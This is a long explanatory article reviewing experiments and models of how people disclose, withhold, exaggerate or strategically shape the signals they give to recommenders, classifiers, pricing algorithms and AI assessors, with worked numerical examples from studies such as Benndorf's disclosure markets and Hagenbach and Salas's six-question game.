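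Benndorf and colleagues explain this by how many steps ahead people think. The worker with 607 should reveal even if she expects the others to choose at random. The worker with 582 should reveal only if she expects the worker with 607 to do so, and the worker with 448 needs five such steps. Staying silent when silence is the right choice never takes more than one step. The number of steps a choice required strongly predicted whether people got it right.

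Workers might also stay silent to spare the others, since revealing lowers the average that silent workers earn. In another of the markets, the best worker gained 200 points by revealing and reduced the earnings of each of the other five by 60. In the neutral version, 89 percent revealed anyway, so consideration for others can explain only a little of the silence.

Staying silent was sometimes the better choice, however. If the others chose independently at the rates in the neutral column, the worker with 448 would earn about 365 on average by staying silent and 348 by revealing, because enough of the better workers also stayed silent. A worker in her position who reasoned perfectly, but expected everyone else to do so too, would have revealed and earned less on average.

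Giving people more information about the other workers did not help them make the predicted choice. In the health version, some groups saw all six workers' choices after every round, while the rest saw only their own earnings and the market wage. The groups with more information made the predicted choice 81 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for the rest. People in every version improved with practice, and by the end more than 90 percent of choices in the neutral version matched the prediction.

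### The subject changes what silence means

In an experiment by Benndorf and colleagues, workers who should have revealed their information stayed silent 34 percent of the time when it was labeled as health information and 21 percent of the time when it was not, even though the label didn't change anyone's payoffs. Benndorf and colleagues attribute the difference to a preference for privacy. The information was not about the participants' own health, so the effect could be larger when people are hiding something real.

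A receiver would therefore have to interpret silence differently in the two versions. In the most demanding market, silent workers' productivity averaged about 366 when it was a "number" and 412 when it was their health. A receiver that assumed the worst would have estimated 200 for both groups.

Receivers' skepticism can also depend on what the information is about. *Motivated Skepticism* (Hagenbach and Saucet, 2022) compared disclosure games about neutral facts with games about facts that affected the receiver's self-image. Compared with the neutral games, receivers were significantly less skeptical when the skeptical conclusion would have been unflattering to them, but no more skeptical when it would have been flattering.

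Other experiments suggest that receivers can do better. Koch, Penczynski and Zhang (2025), in *Adaptive Skepticism in the Face of Uncertainty*, conclude that buyers' skepticism may adjust appropriately in some contexts, and that naivety may be less common when realistic features prompt people to look more closely. In an auction experiment by Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey (1989), sellers could reveal the quality of their goods, and participants learned over several rounds to play the full-disclosure equilibrium. Jin and colleagues point out that auctions introduce biases of their own. Even so, the half-point error Jin and colleagues found is better evidence that people can misread silence than of how badly they will misread it in other settings.

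Receivers can also discourage disclosure even when they interpret silence correctly. In a follow-up that Benndorf summarizes in his dissertation, participants also played the employers, and they bid less competitively for workers who had revealed their productivity. Low-productivity workers therefore revealed less often than they did without human employers, although high-productivity workers revealed more often. In the same follow-up, cutting the cost of revealing to almost nothing greatly increased disclosure, as the theory predicts.

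### Films without reviews

Film studios usually show a film to critics before its release. When a studio doesn't, moviegoers should conclude that the film is probably bad. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012), in *To Review or Not to Review?*, compared 1,303 widely released films and found that withholding a film from critics was associated with 10 to 30 percent more revenue at the US box office. Audiences also tended to be disappointed by these films, as you would expect if they had assumed that unreviewed films were about average.

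A second paper, *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2013), covers 1,414 films released from 2000 to 2009. Studios withheld 163 of them from critics before release, and critics later ranked these 32 percentile points lower on average than the others. The paper compares the two groups' revenues after adjusting for differences such as critics' ratings, budget, advertising and the number of theaters.

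Films that studios withheld from critics before release earned more, but this doesn't prove that withholding them caused the extra revenue. Brown and colleagues caution that an acclaimed film would probably not have earned more if its studio had withheld it. Studios may withhold the kinds of films that do well without critics, such as horror films, which were overrepresented among those withheld. But an earlier version of *To Review or Not to Review?*, based on 856 films, found that withheld films earned a 15 percent premium in the US and none in foreign markets or DVD sales. This fits the idea that moviegoers misjudged the lack of reviews, because reviews would usually have appeared before the foreign and DVD releases.

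Studios rarely withheld films, which is odd if withholding pays. The same early version suggests that they overestimated how skeptical moviegoers were. In the later data, the share of films withheld rose from about 6 percent in 2000–2005 to 18 percent in 2006–2009, and Brown and colleagues think studios may have been learning. Studios may have taken years to judge moviegoers accurately, despite having a great deal of money at stake, whereas senders in the secret-number game judged their receivers accurately within an hour or so.

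Other organizations withhold bad results. Jin and colleagues cite Luca and Smith (2015), who found that lower-ranked MBA programs were less likely to display their ranking on their websites. Jin and colleagues also note that most restaurants don't post their hygiene grades unless the law requires it, even when the city sends them a scorecard. These cases show that withholding happens outside the laboratory, but they are weaker evidence of its cause. A restaurant might not post its grade because customers draw no conclusion from a missing one, or because the staff neglected to put it up.

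### When the receiver is a machine

A reward learner wouldn't make the mistakes that receivers made in Jin and colleagues' experiment. Seeing a table of reporting rates didn't change people's guesses, but a program could use the table to calculate the average unreported number immediately. It could even do so without the table, because the frequency of each number is known. A reward learner seldom has that information about people's tastes.

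A designer could just as easily program a learner to assume the worst when someone stays silent. The accuracy of its estimates would depend on what people expect it to do. Senders who got no feedback still predicted receivers' guesses well, perhaps by asking themselves what they would guess. This method could fail with a machine. Suppose senders expect a guess of about 2.25 after silence, as they would from a person, but the machine always guesses 1. Most senders with a 2 would stay silent and do worse than if they had reported it, and the machine would underestimate silent people's numbers by about 0.7 on average.

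Announcing the rule for interpreting silence could help, depending on the rule. Benndorf and colleagues' participants knew exactly how their pay would be set if they stayed silent, but many still chose wrongly because that pay depended on what five other people did. If a learner announces that it will always guess 1 after silence, a sender with a 2 doesn't have to consider what anyone else will do. That decision takes only one step of reasoning, and in the neutral version of the experiment, workers who needed only one step to see that they should reveal did so about nine times in ten or more.

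A learner also needs feedback when it misreads a silence. In the secret-number game, only the receivers who saw the true number after each guess stopped guessing too high. Dana's assistant is more like the receivers without feedback. When she cancels a wine bar booking by phone, it gets no signal that it misread her silence. Its record will contain only what she chose to reveal, even if it grows for years.

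Developers could try to solve this by paying a sample of users to reveal what they normally withhold, but the people who agreed might differ from those who didn't. In another experiment in Benndorf's dissertation, he and Normann offered to buy participants' personal data on behalf of a large German company. About five in six were willing to sell, and some sold their contact details for as little as €5. The remaining sixth refused at any price offered, which in one treatment went as high as €50. A paid sample would leave out these people, whose silence is the most important for the learner to interpret correctly.

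## How people adjust their signals to steer an algorithm

In the secret-number game, a sender's message affected only one guess. People who use a music or video service respond to the same algorithm repeatedly, and each response can change what it recommends next. They can therefore steer it by giving up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later.

### Trading enjoyment now for better recommendations

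*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* models this trade. A strategic user maximizes her total enjoyment, including enjoyment from later recommendations, whereas a naive user considers only the present.

One of its examples is an Instagram user who wants to watch a cat video but expects her feed to fill with them if she does. To put numbers on this, suppose watching it is worth 1 to her, and each later video is worth 0.6 if her feed stays varied but 0.3 if it fills with cats. If she will see five more videos, watching gives her 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5 and skipping gives her 5 × 0.6 = 3, so she skips a video she would have enjoyed. If she will see three more, watching gives her 1.9 and skipping gives her 1.8, so she watches.

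If she thinks the algorithm tracks only likes, she can watch the whole video and simply not like it.

The model therefore makes two predictions that researchers can test without knowing anyone's tastes. Strategic users should behave differently when their beliefs about the algorithm change and when they expect to get more out of future recommendations, while naive users should not change their behavior in either case.

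### The music-player experiment

The researchers tested both predictions with a music player they built. They recruited 750 people online and analyzed data from 657, excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually. Each participant listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. The player always chose songs at random, so participants' behavior had no effect on what they heard, and only their beliefs about the algorithm varied.

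Half of the participants expected personal recommendations at the end of the study, while the other half believed that the researchers wanted to find out what music people in general like. In the first session, everyone used the music player as they normally would. Before the second, one group read that the algorithm would now pay more attention to likes and dislikes, another read that it would pay more attention to listening time, and a third read nothing about how it worked. The study included all six combinations of these conditions.

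People rated an average of 11.7 songs in the second session if they had read that likes and dislikes counted, and 6.4 if they had read that listening time counted. Adjusted for behavior in the first session, the first group's average was 2.9 songs higher than that of the group given no information, and the second group's was 3.0 lower.

People who were told to expect recommendations gave 3.6 more ratings than people who were not. They also skipped three more songs within the first five seconds, clicked the player's other controls about seven more times, and spent roughly a fifth less time on each song. The researchers suggest that these people were sorting through songs to train the algorithm instead of settling down to listen. People who skip faster hear more songs and so have more to rate, but the researchers reached the same conclusions using ratings per song.

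The effects on listening time were weaker than the theory suggests. People who think listening time counts should spend longer on songs they like and less time on the rest, which would make their listening times more varied. Listening times did vary somewhat more than in the group with no information, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Average listening time did not differ significantly between the groups.

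The researchers also expected the information to have a larger effect on people who were going to receive recommendations, since they had the most reason to care which signals counted. They found no clear sign of this. Their explanation is that people already believe likes work best, so those expecting recommendations gave more likes whatever they had read. But people who expected no recommendations responded to the information about as much, perhaps out of habit from other services or to help the researchers.

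Psychologists call that last possibility a demand effect, meaning that participants do what they think the experimenter wants. The researchers argue that it cannot explain their main results. People who read the instructions about listening time rated fewer songs, even though those instructions did not mention ratings. People who expected recommendations also used the player's other controls more, which no instructions mentioned. Each participant saw only one description of the study's purpose, so they would have had difficulty guessing what the researchers were comparing.

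This argument is more convincing for the promise of recommendations than for the information about the algorithm. A person who only wants to follow instructions might well stop using the rating buttons after reading that listening time counts. The promise also had a larger effect on people with more to gain from it, raising the number of ratings by 4.7 among people who used music services more than once a week and by 1.5 among everyone else. Age mattered less than the researchers had expected, since people over 35 also changed their behavior.

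None of this shows that anyone gave a false rating, since a person can rate six songs or twelve and be honest about each one. The instructions changed how often people left songs unrated, and therefore what an unrated song meant. Leaving a song unrated is stronger evidence of a person's tastes if they think ratings count than if they think ratings hardly matter.

### Ignoring things they like

Some people say they send algorithms misleading signals. After the experiment, the researchers asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to their algorithms or hide things from them. About 47 percent described changing their behavior to influence later recommendations, 28 percent did not, and the rest gave unclear answers.

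These percentages are rough. The researchers had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten separate sessions, and the 47 percent is an average with a standard deviation of 19 points. The question also gave examples of strategic behavior, such as giving a song a thumbs-up just to get similar ones, which may have encouraged people to report it.

One participant said they sometimes like a song but don't give it a thumbs-up, to avoid a feed full of similar artists. Another hated a Blink-182 song that came up during the experiment but gave it a thumbs-up anyway, hoping to hear more punk. Some let mediocre songs by a favorite artist play to the end so that the artist will keep appearing. An algorithm that treats a thumbs-up as a direct measure of liking will underestimate how much the first participant liked the song and overestimate how much the second one did.

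Trying to influence a feed may be much more common than avoiding things one likes in order to do so. In the TikTok survey by Haupt and colleagues, most of the 100 respondents curated their feeds, but only nine said they avoid things for fear of clogging their feeds and would watch them in a private mode that recorded nothing.

### Data from one algorithm can mislead the next

Cen and colleagues worked out how such behavior affects a platform's data. In their example, a video service classifies viewers as watching only horror, only comedy, or anything. Suppose one viewer would enjoy 80 percent of its horror films and 60 percent of its comedies. If she clicks on everything she would enjoy, the service classifies her as watching anything and shows her equal amounts of both, so she enjoys 70 percent of its recommendations. If she ignores the comedies, it shows her almost only horror, and she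 enjoys about 80 percent. The service also benefits, because it wants clicks.

In this example, the service never does worse with a strategic viewer than with a naive one, as long as it keeps the same algorithm. But its records can mislead it when it considers a change. Suppose it wants to cut violent content and show only comedies. Its records contain no clicks on comedies from this viewer, so it expects her to ignore everything it shows her. In fact, she would click on six in ten, because she had ignored comedies she liked in response to the old algorithm. Cen and colleagues prove that a platform can predict that a change will lose it clicks when the change would gain them.

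A platform's prediction of how strategic users will respond to a new algorithm can be badly wrong, even if the new algorithm is almost identical to the old one and the platform can represent nearly any pattern of behavior. A small change to the algorithm can make a different strategy best for a user, who then changes how she responds to everything. If users are naive, a platform with detailed enough models can make the error arbitrarily small. These proofs show that such failures can happen, but not how often they happen on real platforms.

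A more detailed model of users can also backfire. The listener who gave the Blink-182 song a thumbs-up was relying on the service to treat it as a request for punk. A more precise model might treat the thumbs-up as a sign that the listener loves that particular song, and the service would play others like it. The listener would then need another way to ask for punk. Cen and colleagues show that a platform can end up worse off when it improves its model in this way, because users move even further from their natural behavior to get what they want.

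The same problem can affect the tests that platforms use to compare algorithms. A platform would normally adopt a new algorithm that gets more likes than the old one. But *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* points out that people may be clicking "like" more often because the new recommendations are worse and they are trying to fix them.

### Who loses

The horror fan's strategy harms no other viewers, because the service in that example learns only about her. Haupt and colleagues consider a platform that learns from a whole population, and find that the burden falls more heavily on some users than on others.

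In one example, some content appeals only to the majority, some only to a minority, and some, called mainstream, to both. The platform observes each new user for a short trial period, then recommends either majority or minority content. It assumes that people watch whatever they like. Majority users who do this are easy to classify because the platform associates mainstream content with the majority. Minority users who watch mainstream content risk being mistaken for majority users.

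Suppose a minority user would enjoy nine in ten mainstream items and nine in ten minority items, and cares twice as much about later recommendations as about the trial. If she watches everything she would enjoy, the platform has a 19 percent chance of misclassifying her. She would then lose 1.8 units of later enjoyment, so she loses about 0.35 on average. If she avoids mainstream content during the trial, she removes that risk but loses 0.30, so she does better giving up half of what she would have enjoyed in the trial.

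A minority user who avoids mainstream content also affects other minority users. When many of them avoid it, the platform infers that the minority dislikes it, and anyone who watches it looks even less like a member of the minority. Haupt and colleagues prove that, in a population with two groups, each member of a group that exaggerates its tastes would do at least as well if the others in the group stopped exaggerating.

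In this example, the platform could recommend mainstream content to everyone. Users would enjoy it almost as much as their favorites and would have no reason to exaggerate. But the platform would have to know their tastes already to see that this was a good idea.

*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) studies a recommender that tolerates some error in order to simplify its model of people's tastes. If everyone rates truthfully, the simplified model leaves out the minority's tastes, so majority users get their favorite items while minority users get popular ones they don't like. Majority users can improve the minority's recommendations by giving minority favorites higher ratings than they think those items deserve.

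### Training an AI to be fair

*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) describes two experiments with the same basic design as Treiman and colleagues' 2024 ultimatum-game studies. In the first experiment, 213 people each responded to 24 proposals for splitting $10. Each proposal came from either an AI or another person and offered the participant between $1 and $6. If the participant rejected it, neither side got anything. About half of the participants believed that their answers would train an AI they would meet in a later session. A webcam icon and the words "Offer used to train AI" reminded them of this.

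People who thought they were training an AI rejected significantly more offers of $3 or less than people who did not. The two groups accepted offers of $4 or more equally often. The reported test result implies that the groups differed by about 0.36 standard deviations in how often they accepted unfair offers, a modest effect.

Rejecting money also cost participants little. Their bonus was 5 percent of what they had earned in one randomly chosen round, so rejecting $3 cost them 15 cents if that round was chosen and nothing otherwise. The experiment shows that people will pay a little to train an AI, but it didn't test what they would do if the choice affected larger sums, such as their rent.

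These participants may also have hoped for better offers in the later session, where the bonus rate was three times as high. A second experiment therefore added people who believed they were training an AI that only other participants would encounter. They also rejected more unfair offers, so personal gain can't be the whole explanation. The 2024 studies found the same change whether or not people could benefit directly from the training. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*.

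It is less clear that people were deliberately steering the AI. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) reversed the financial incentive in three later experiments. Some participants trained an AI that would respond to their own proposals in a later session. If it learned to accept $1 out of $10, they could keep the other $9. To earn the most, they should have accepted every offer, both for the money now and to teach the AI to accept low offers later, but participants rejected unfair offers.

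The researchers conclude that people relied more on intuition than on calculation. The result is strong evidence that people weren't steering the AI for profit, but they might still have been steering it on principle, since an AI that rejects unfair offers gives everyone a reason to make fair ones. The researchers did not ask participants about their motives in the 2024 studies, and Kool said that people "may not really be thinking about the future consequences".

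The 2024 studies also found that people who had trained an AI still behaved as they had during training when they came back for another session, even though they knew that no AI would learn from their answers this time. Since their answers could no longer influence an AI, Treiman and colleagues conclude that the new behavior had become a habit. A developer who wants to know how people behave when no algorithm is learning from them therefore cannot just turn off the learning and observe the same people.

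### Only people who read the notice changed

Real services may mention AI training only in a consent notice, and they don't usually display a webcam icon beside every choice. *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026) tested whether such notices change behavior in the same bargaining game. In the first of two experiments, some participants could decide whether to allow AI training and whether to read about how it would use their answers. Most agreed to the training, and most chose not to read about it.

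People who read the explanation rejected unfair offers more often, while those who agreed without reading it behaved much like people who didn't know about the training. In a second experiment, people spent about as long on a brief explanation as on a detailed one, and changed their behavior by similar amounts.

This fits the earlier results if people change their behavior only when they have the training in mind, because the webcam icon reminded participants of it throughout. But people chose whether to read the consent notice, and those who care most about fairness may be the most likely to read it. If so, the readers might have rejected more unfair offers anyway.

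Whatever the reason, training data collected this way would mix the choices of two groups who behave differently. Suppose people who read the company's notice reject 60 percent of unfair offers, people who don't read it reject 40 percent, and one person in five reads it. An AI trained on everyone's answers would learn a rejection rate of 44 percent. If the company then made the notice more prominent and half of its users read it, the rate would rise to 50 percent without any change in what people thought was fair.

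None of these experiments involved a chat assistant, but people have deliberately trained chatbots. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter. Treiman and colleagues recount in the 2023 paper that users set out to teach it racist and sexist language, and that Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours.

More recent advice encourages people to bargain with AI companies over their data. *A Short Guide to Data Strikes and Conscious Data Contribution* tells users of today's chat assistants to opt out of training by default and to consider opting in if they receive direct benefits. The guide is advocacy and does not measure how many people do this. If some users opted out, the company would learn only from the rest.

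### Distortion or clearer communication

Suppose Dana loves a steakhouse but wants to eat there only once a month. Whenever she gives a restaurant five stars, her assistant books several more like it, so she leaves the steakhouse unrated. The missing rating is accurate if a rating means "book more places like this", but misleading if it means "I enjoyed this dinner", in which case the assistant will overlook the steakhouse when it plans her birthday.

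Researchers can therefore describe the same behavior as either distortion or communication. It can be seen as communication because people know things about their tastes that an algorithm cannot observe, and they have only a few buttons for conveying them. Cen and colleagues prove that if a platform and a user have identical goals, the platform does at least as well when the user is strategic as when she is naive, and they call strategic behavior in such cases a form of coordination. Several participants in the music-player study said they were trying to help the algorithm, much as the teachers in the colored-grid experiment took detours to help a learner. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* predicts that users who do behave strategically will often be fairly cooperative, for example by promoting creators they like.

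A signal distorted for one purpose rarely serves only that purpose. If a music service uses a thumbs-up to decide what to play for other listeners, the Blink-182 fan has recommended a song they hate. If the service uses the same data to predict how people would respond to a new algorithm, it can make the mistakes that Cen and colleagues describe. Haupt and colleagues show that exaggeration can hurt other users even when everyone, including the platform, has the same goals.

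Communication also requires both sides to agree on what a signal means. Haupt and colleagues asked TikTok users which of several unrelated videos they would watch to get more sports content. Most chose beard-cutting in one scenario and weight loss in another. More than half of respondents said they chose based on which videos they associated with men or with women. If TikTok's algorithm does not make the same associations, users who chose beard-cutting will get more videos about beards.

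The best evidence for the communication view would be that people who steer an algorithm get better recommendations. The music-player experiment did not test whether they do, and the paper leaves that question to future research. Even a positive result would show only that the signals worked for the people who sent them under that algorithm.

The bargaining studies are harder to classify because whether their data are distorted depends on the goal. An AI trained on the data would overestimate how often people reject unfair offers in ordinary life, so the data are distorted for predicting behavior. But people who know their choices will train an AI may be showing how they think it should behave. If the goal is to learn what people consider fair, their answers during training might be better evidence than their ordinary choices.

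Haupt and colleagues suggest that platforms can avoid some of these problems by relying on explicit feedback, such as likes and follows. They argue that a platform can use this feedback without considering strategic behavior, because a user can say she wants fewer videos like the one she is watching without having to stop watching it. But a user also gives up almost nothing by liking a video she didn't enjoy, and some people in their survey did so.

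## How people hide from or mislead an algorithm

People who curate a feed want the algorithm to act on what they show it, but Dana wants to hide from her assistant that she has stopped drinking. Keeping quiet about wine may not be enough, because the assistant can also infer this from what she does reveal, such as a new liking for juice bars. To keep it hidden, she has to work out which of her other habits reveal it.

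### Hiding one answer among six

In *Strategic Information Disclosure to Classification Algorithms* (Hagenbach and Salas, 2025), 970 people answered six questions about themselves: their gender, whether they had children, whether they were married or living with a partner, how much music they listened to, whether they preferred chocolate or vanilla ice cream, and whether they favored nuclear power. They then played four rounds against an algorithm. In each round, the algorithm tried to guess one of their answers, the target, and they chose which of the six answers to reveal and which to hide, but they couldn't lie.

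Participants started each round with £3.20 and paid 20p for every answer they hid. They also lost £2 times the probability that the algorithm assigned to their true answer, which meant losing £2 at 100% and £1 at 50%. Nobody saw the algorithm's guesses between rounds.

The algorithm was a Naive Bayes classifier, a simple and widely used method, which Hagenbach and Salas trained on the answers of 505 other people. It starts with the share of those people who gave each answer to the target question, and then adjusts for every answer the participant reveals:

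P(target answer | revealed answers) ∝ P(target answer) × P(first revealed answer | target answer) × P(second revealed answer | target answer) × …

The method is called "naive" because it assumes that, among people with the same target answer, the other answers are unrelated to one another, so each counts separately. The formula leaves out any hidden answer. If a participant hides everything, the estimate stays at the target answer's share in the training sample.

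### When the truth misleads

In the training sample, 47 percent of people were married or living with a partner, 47 percent had children, and the correlation between the two was 0.47. Those figures imply roughly this split among 1,000 people:

| | Children | No children |
|---|---|---|
| Married | 338 | 132 |
| Not married | 132 | 398 |

In a version of the game with only two traits, marital status and having children, an unmarried mother who wants to hide that she is unmarried can mislead the algorithm by truthfully revealing that she has children. If she hides both answers, the algorithm puts the probability that she is unmarried at 53 percent. If she reveals that she has children, it bases its estimate on the 470 parents, most of whom are married, and the probability falls to 28 percent. Including the 20p she saves by revealing this, she ends up with £2.44 instead of £1.74.

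If a married mother reveals that she has children, the probability of the truth rises from 47 to 72 percent. She ends up with £1.56 if she reveals this and £1.86 if she hides both answers.

Hagenbach and Salas call people common if their two answers usually go together and uncommon if they don't. Given the experiment's payments, a common person should hide both the target and the answer related to it, while an uncommon person should hide only the target. Tastes in ice cream and time spent on music had almost no relation to the other answers, so when either was the target, everyone should have hidden only that answer.

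Dana's tastes may be unusual in a way that helps her. If she still loves steakhouses with long wine lists, and most people who rate them highly drink, her honest five-star ratings will suggest that she drinks.

### Explaining the algorithm made play worse

About half of the participants read only that the algorithm would use the answers they revealed to deduce the target. The rest also read that the algorithm had learned correlations from about 500 people and could, for example, work out whether men or women tended to spend more time on music. The table shows how often each group chose the best possible set of answers to hide.

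| Target | Basic instructions | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ice cream | 50% | 37% |
| Music | 43% | 32% |
| Marriage | 34% | 32% |
| Nuclear power | 22% | 23% |
| All four | 37% | 31% |

The explanation made no significant difference to play for marriage and nuclear power and made it significantly worse for ice cream and music, although Hagenbach and Salas had predicted it would help. Play got worse because people started to see connections that weren't there. After the game, 53 percent of the group with basic instructions correctly said that no other answer would help much in guessing someone's music habits, compared with 39 percent of the group that read the explanation. The example in the instructions was probably part of the problem, since the share who named gender as the best clue to music rose from 8 to 24 percent, although the correlation was only 0.10. But play also got worse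 for ice cream, which the example didn't mention.

Views on nuclear power did have a hidden connection to gender, since men were more likely to favor it. The explanation raised the share of people who spotted this connection from 21 to 32 percent, and the share who hid their gender from 30 to 41 percent. Hiding gender helped participants whose views were typical of their gender, such as men who favored nuclear power, but it hurt those with atypical views, such as women who favored it, because revealing their gender would have misled the algorithm.

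About 80 percent of participants knew that having children was the best clue to whether someone was married, yet only a third made the best choice. With basic instructions, 34 percent of uncommon participants hid only their marital status, which was the right choice for them, but so did 15 percent of common participants, for whom it was a mistake. Hagenbach and Salas conclude that about a fifth of uncommon participants understood that they could mislead the algorithm.

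These rates overstate how exposed people were. Someone who hid one irrelevant answer counted as having failed, even though this cost her only 20p and barely changed the guess. People hid the target in 80 percent of rounds, and those who read the explanation hid slightly more answers on average. Much of the harm from the explanation therefore probably came from wasted fees rather than better guesses by the algorithm. Still, participants were right in 34 percent of rounds, while always hiding the target and nothing else would have been right in 65 percent, on average.

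Another 488 people read that their revealed answers might later train the algorithm to guess other people's answers. They didn't hide significantly more than the group with basic instructions, Hagenbach and Salas (2025) report in their *Online Appendix*. In the ultimatum-game experiments, people gave up money when they thought they were training an AI, but they could see what refusing an offer would teach it. It wasn't obvious to people in this study which answers would help or harm anyone else.

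### If the algorithm interpreted silence

Hagenbach and Salas's classifier is naive in that it infers nothing from a hidden answer. It treats a revealed answer as if everyone were equally likely to reveal it, so an unmarried mother can mislead it by revealing a true answer.

Suppose instead that the algorithm used strategy-aware inference and assumed that everyone responds optimally to the naive version. Against that version, married parents should hide their children and unmarried parents should reveal them, so the algorithm would infer that any parent who revealed her children was unmarried.

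Married parents could then fool the algorithm by revealing their children, so this can't last either. The two-trait game has an equilibrium in which all unmarried parents and about half of married ones reveal their children. The algorithm then gives people who reveal children a 57 percent chance of being married, compared with 47 percent for people who hide both answers. That ten-point difference costs a married parent 20p, exactly what she saves by not hiding that she has children. An unmarried parent can still mislead the algorithm, but she lowers the probability it gives to her being unmarried only to 43 percent, instead of 28.

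Real systems may well draw inferences from what people withhold. *I Prefer Not To Say* (2022) examines models such as those that set insurance prices, where customers can choose whether to share some of their data. It shows that a refusal to share is itself informative, and proposes that models use only the data people agreed to share, not what a refusal implies. If a company changes its model to use refusals, the pattern of refusals can change too, because, as *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (2020) points out, which data people withhold depends on the classifier they face.

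### Hiding in ordinary text

Participants in the six-question game could see every item of information and had a button to hide each one. People talking to a chat assistant can't see each item of information laid out or hide it with a button. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 people short texts from which a language model could infer one personal attribute, such as the writer's age, income or occupation. People did only slightly better than chance when asked which of eight attributes a model could infer.

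The researchers then revealed the attribute and asked people to rewrite the text so that a model could no longer infer it. Only 28 percent of the rewrites worked. Most people paraphrased, which was the least effective approach, presumably because the clue was in the content rather than the wording. Making the text vaguer or more abstract worked better. ChatGPT did better than people, while Rescriber, a tool built to remove personal details, did worse.

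The texts were synthetic online comments, and participants received the same fee whether or not their rewrites worked. People might take more care with their own secrets. But they would first have to notice that their writing revealed them, whereas Wang and colleagues told participants exactly what to hide.

### Lying to get a lower price

When nobody can check their answers, people can lie instead of hiding. In *Strategic responses to personalized pricing and demand for privacy*, Bó, Chen and Hakimov (2024) offered participants a lottery ticket with a 50 percent chance of winning £5, at a price that could depend on their survey answers.

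The researchers first surveyed 804 people who had no reason to lie, and asked how much they would pay for the ticket. They then built two pricing models. One used answers to ten questions related to risk, such as what the person would do if an investment lost 14 percent of its value. The other used ratings of ten film genres. The film ratings explained 11 percent of the variation in what people would pay, almost as much as the 14 percent explained by the risk questions.

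About 300 new participants then took each survey, knowing that an algorithm might use their answers to set their price. Seven of the ten risk answers differed from the honest sample's in average, spread or distribution, but only two of the ten film ratings did. The risk group's answers lowered the model's estimate of what they would pay by 8 or 9p (about 4 percent), while the film group's answers didn't lower it.

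Three tests on each of ten questions will produce some differences by chance, so two altered film ratings are weak evidence that anyone was lying. The researchers later ran a better comparison, with about 150 more people per survey who knew that the price was fixed in advance. Four risk answers differed from those of the new groups, but no film ratings did. The drop in the risk group's estimate was about 6p and still significant. The film group may hardly have tried to manipulate the price, or people may have changed their ratings in ways that canceled each other out.

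Even the risk group made the mistake of exaggerating how much they expected their incomes to grow. Honest people who expected higher incomes tended to be willing to pay more for the ticket, so the exaggeration did no harm only because the final pricing model left out the question about income growth.

Participants could also pay 10p to hide their answers before they saw the price. Those who did were charged a standard £1.85, while the algorithm charged everyone else £1.09, £1.85 or £2.09. In the film group, 23 percent bought privacy, compared with 31 percent of the risk group, although Bó and colleagues had expected the film group to buy more because its members would find it harder to lie well. Among people who didn't buy it, 76 percent of the film group and 33 percent of the risk group faced the highest price. Hiding their answers would have saved them 14p after the fee.

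Bó and colleagues find it most convincing that people thought their taste in films would have little effect on the price. Someone who believes that has no reason to lie or to pay for privacy. People may also have bought privacy for its own sake, since participants in the later groups rated the risk questions as more sensitive, at 3.5 out of 10 compared with 1.6 for films.

### Performing for an AI assessor

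Job applicants rarely know how an AI will score them, so they rely on general ideas about which traits it will score highly. Across 12 studies with 13,342 people in total, *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) found that people present themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they expect an AI rather than a human to assess them.

In a study of 1,138 people, participants described themselves as more analytical when they expected a human to assess them, and more so when they expected an AI. Their average self-ratings on a seven-point scale were 5.42 with no assessment, 5.60 with a human assessor and 5.85 with an AI. A second study, with real stakes, asked 1,789 people applying to join a pool of research participants to rank eight of their attributes. Those who expected an algorithm to judge the ranking placed the analytical attributes higher.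 The differences between AI and human assessment were mostly small to moderate, at about a quarter of a standard deviation in the first study.

Goergen and colleagues traced the effect to a belief that AI gives more weight to analysis than to emotion or intuition. When participants wrote down why their expectations of the algorithm might be wrong, the effect disappeared. When they gave a reason why an algorithm might focus on emotions and intuition, they presented themselves as less analytical than people who expected a human to assess them. The second request practically told people what to emphasize, but the first changed how they described themselves without doing so.

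These studies show that people tried to impress the AI, but they don't show that people succeeded. Goergen and colleagues calculate that if an employer accepted only people who scored at least 6 on the analytical scale, 27 percent of participants would pass when assessed by an AI but fail when assessed by a human. This assumes that the employer wants analytical people. An AI that selected for empathy could give the same applicants lower scores. The researchers also warn that people's beliefs about AI may be wrong.

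Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, measured the quality of the work as well. They paid 208 online workers to write captions for 20 images, with a $1 bonus for each caption ranked in the top 30 percent. Workers who expected ChatGPT to grade them wrote longer captions than those who expected a human, averaging 251 characters instead of 229, but spent less time on each. They were also about twice as likely to use outside tools, an estimate based mainly on how often they pasted in text. Among captions of the same length, those by workers who expected ChatGPT received lower grades from both human graders and an OpenAI model. That comparison holds length constant, so writing more may still have helped these workers, but they clearly didn't just do better work for the AI.

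### Why attempts fail

Both of Bó and colleagues' groups could save the same amount of money, so lack of motivation doesn't explain the difference between them. Participants who took the risk survey only had to imagine how a cautious person would answer to lower their price, while those who took the film survey had to know how other people's film ratings relate to what they pay for lottery tickets. Players of the marriage game had to know how marriage relates to having children and whether their own combination was unusual. Hagenbach and Salas explained the algorithm's method but not the data it had learned from, which people needed to know about.

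Even people who are told what counts can misjudge it. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, found that people trying to improve their result from an algorithm underestimated the most important factor and overestimated the least important one. The errors grew when there were more factors or the factors differed more in importance.

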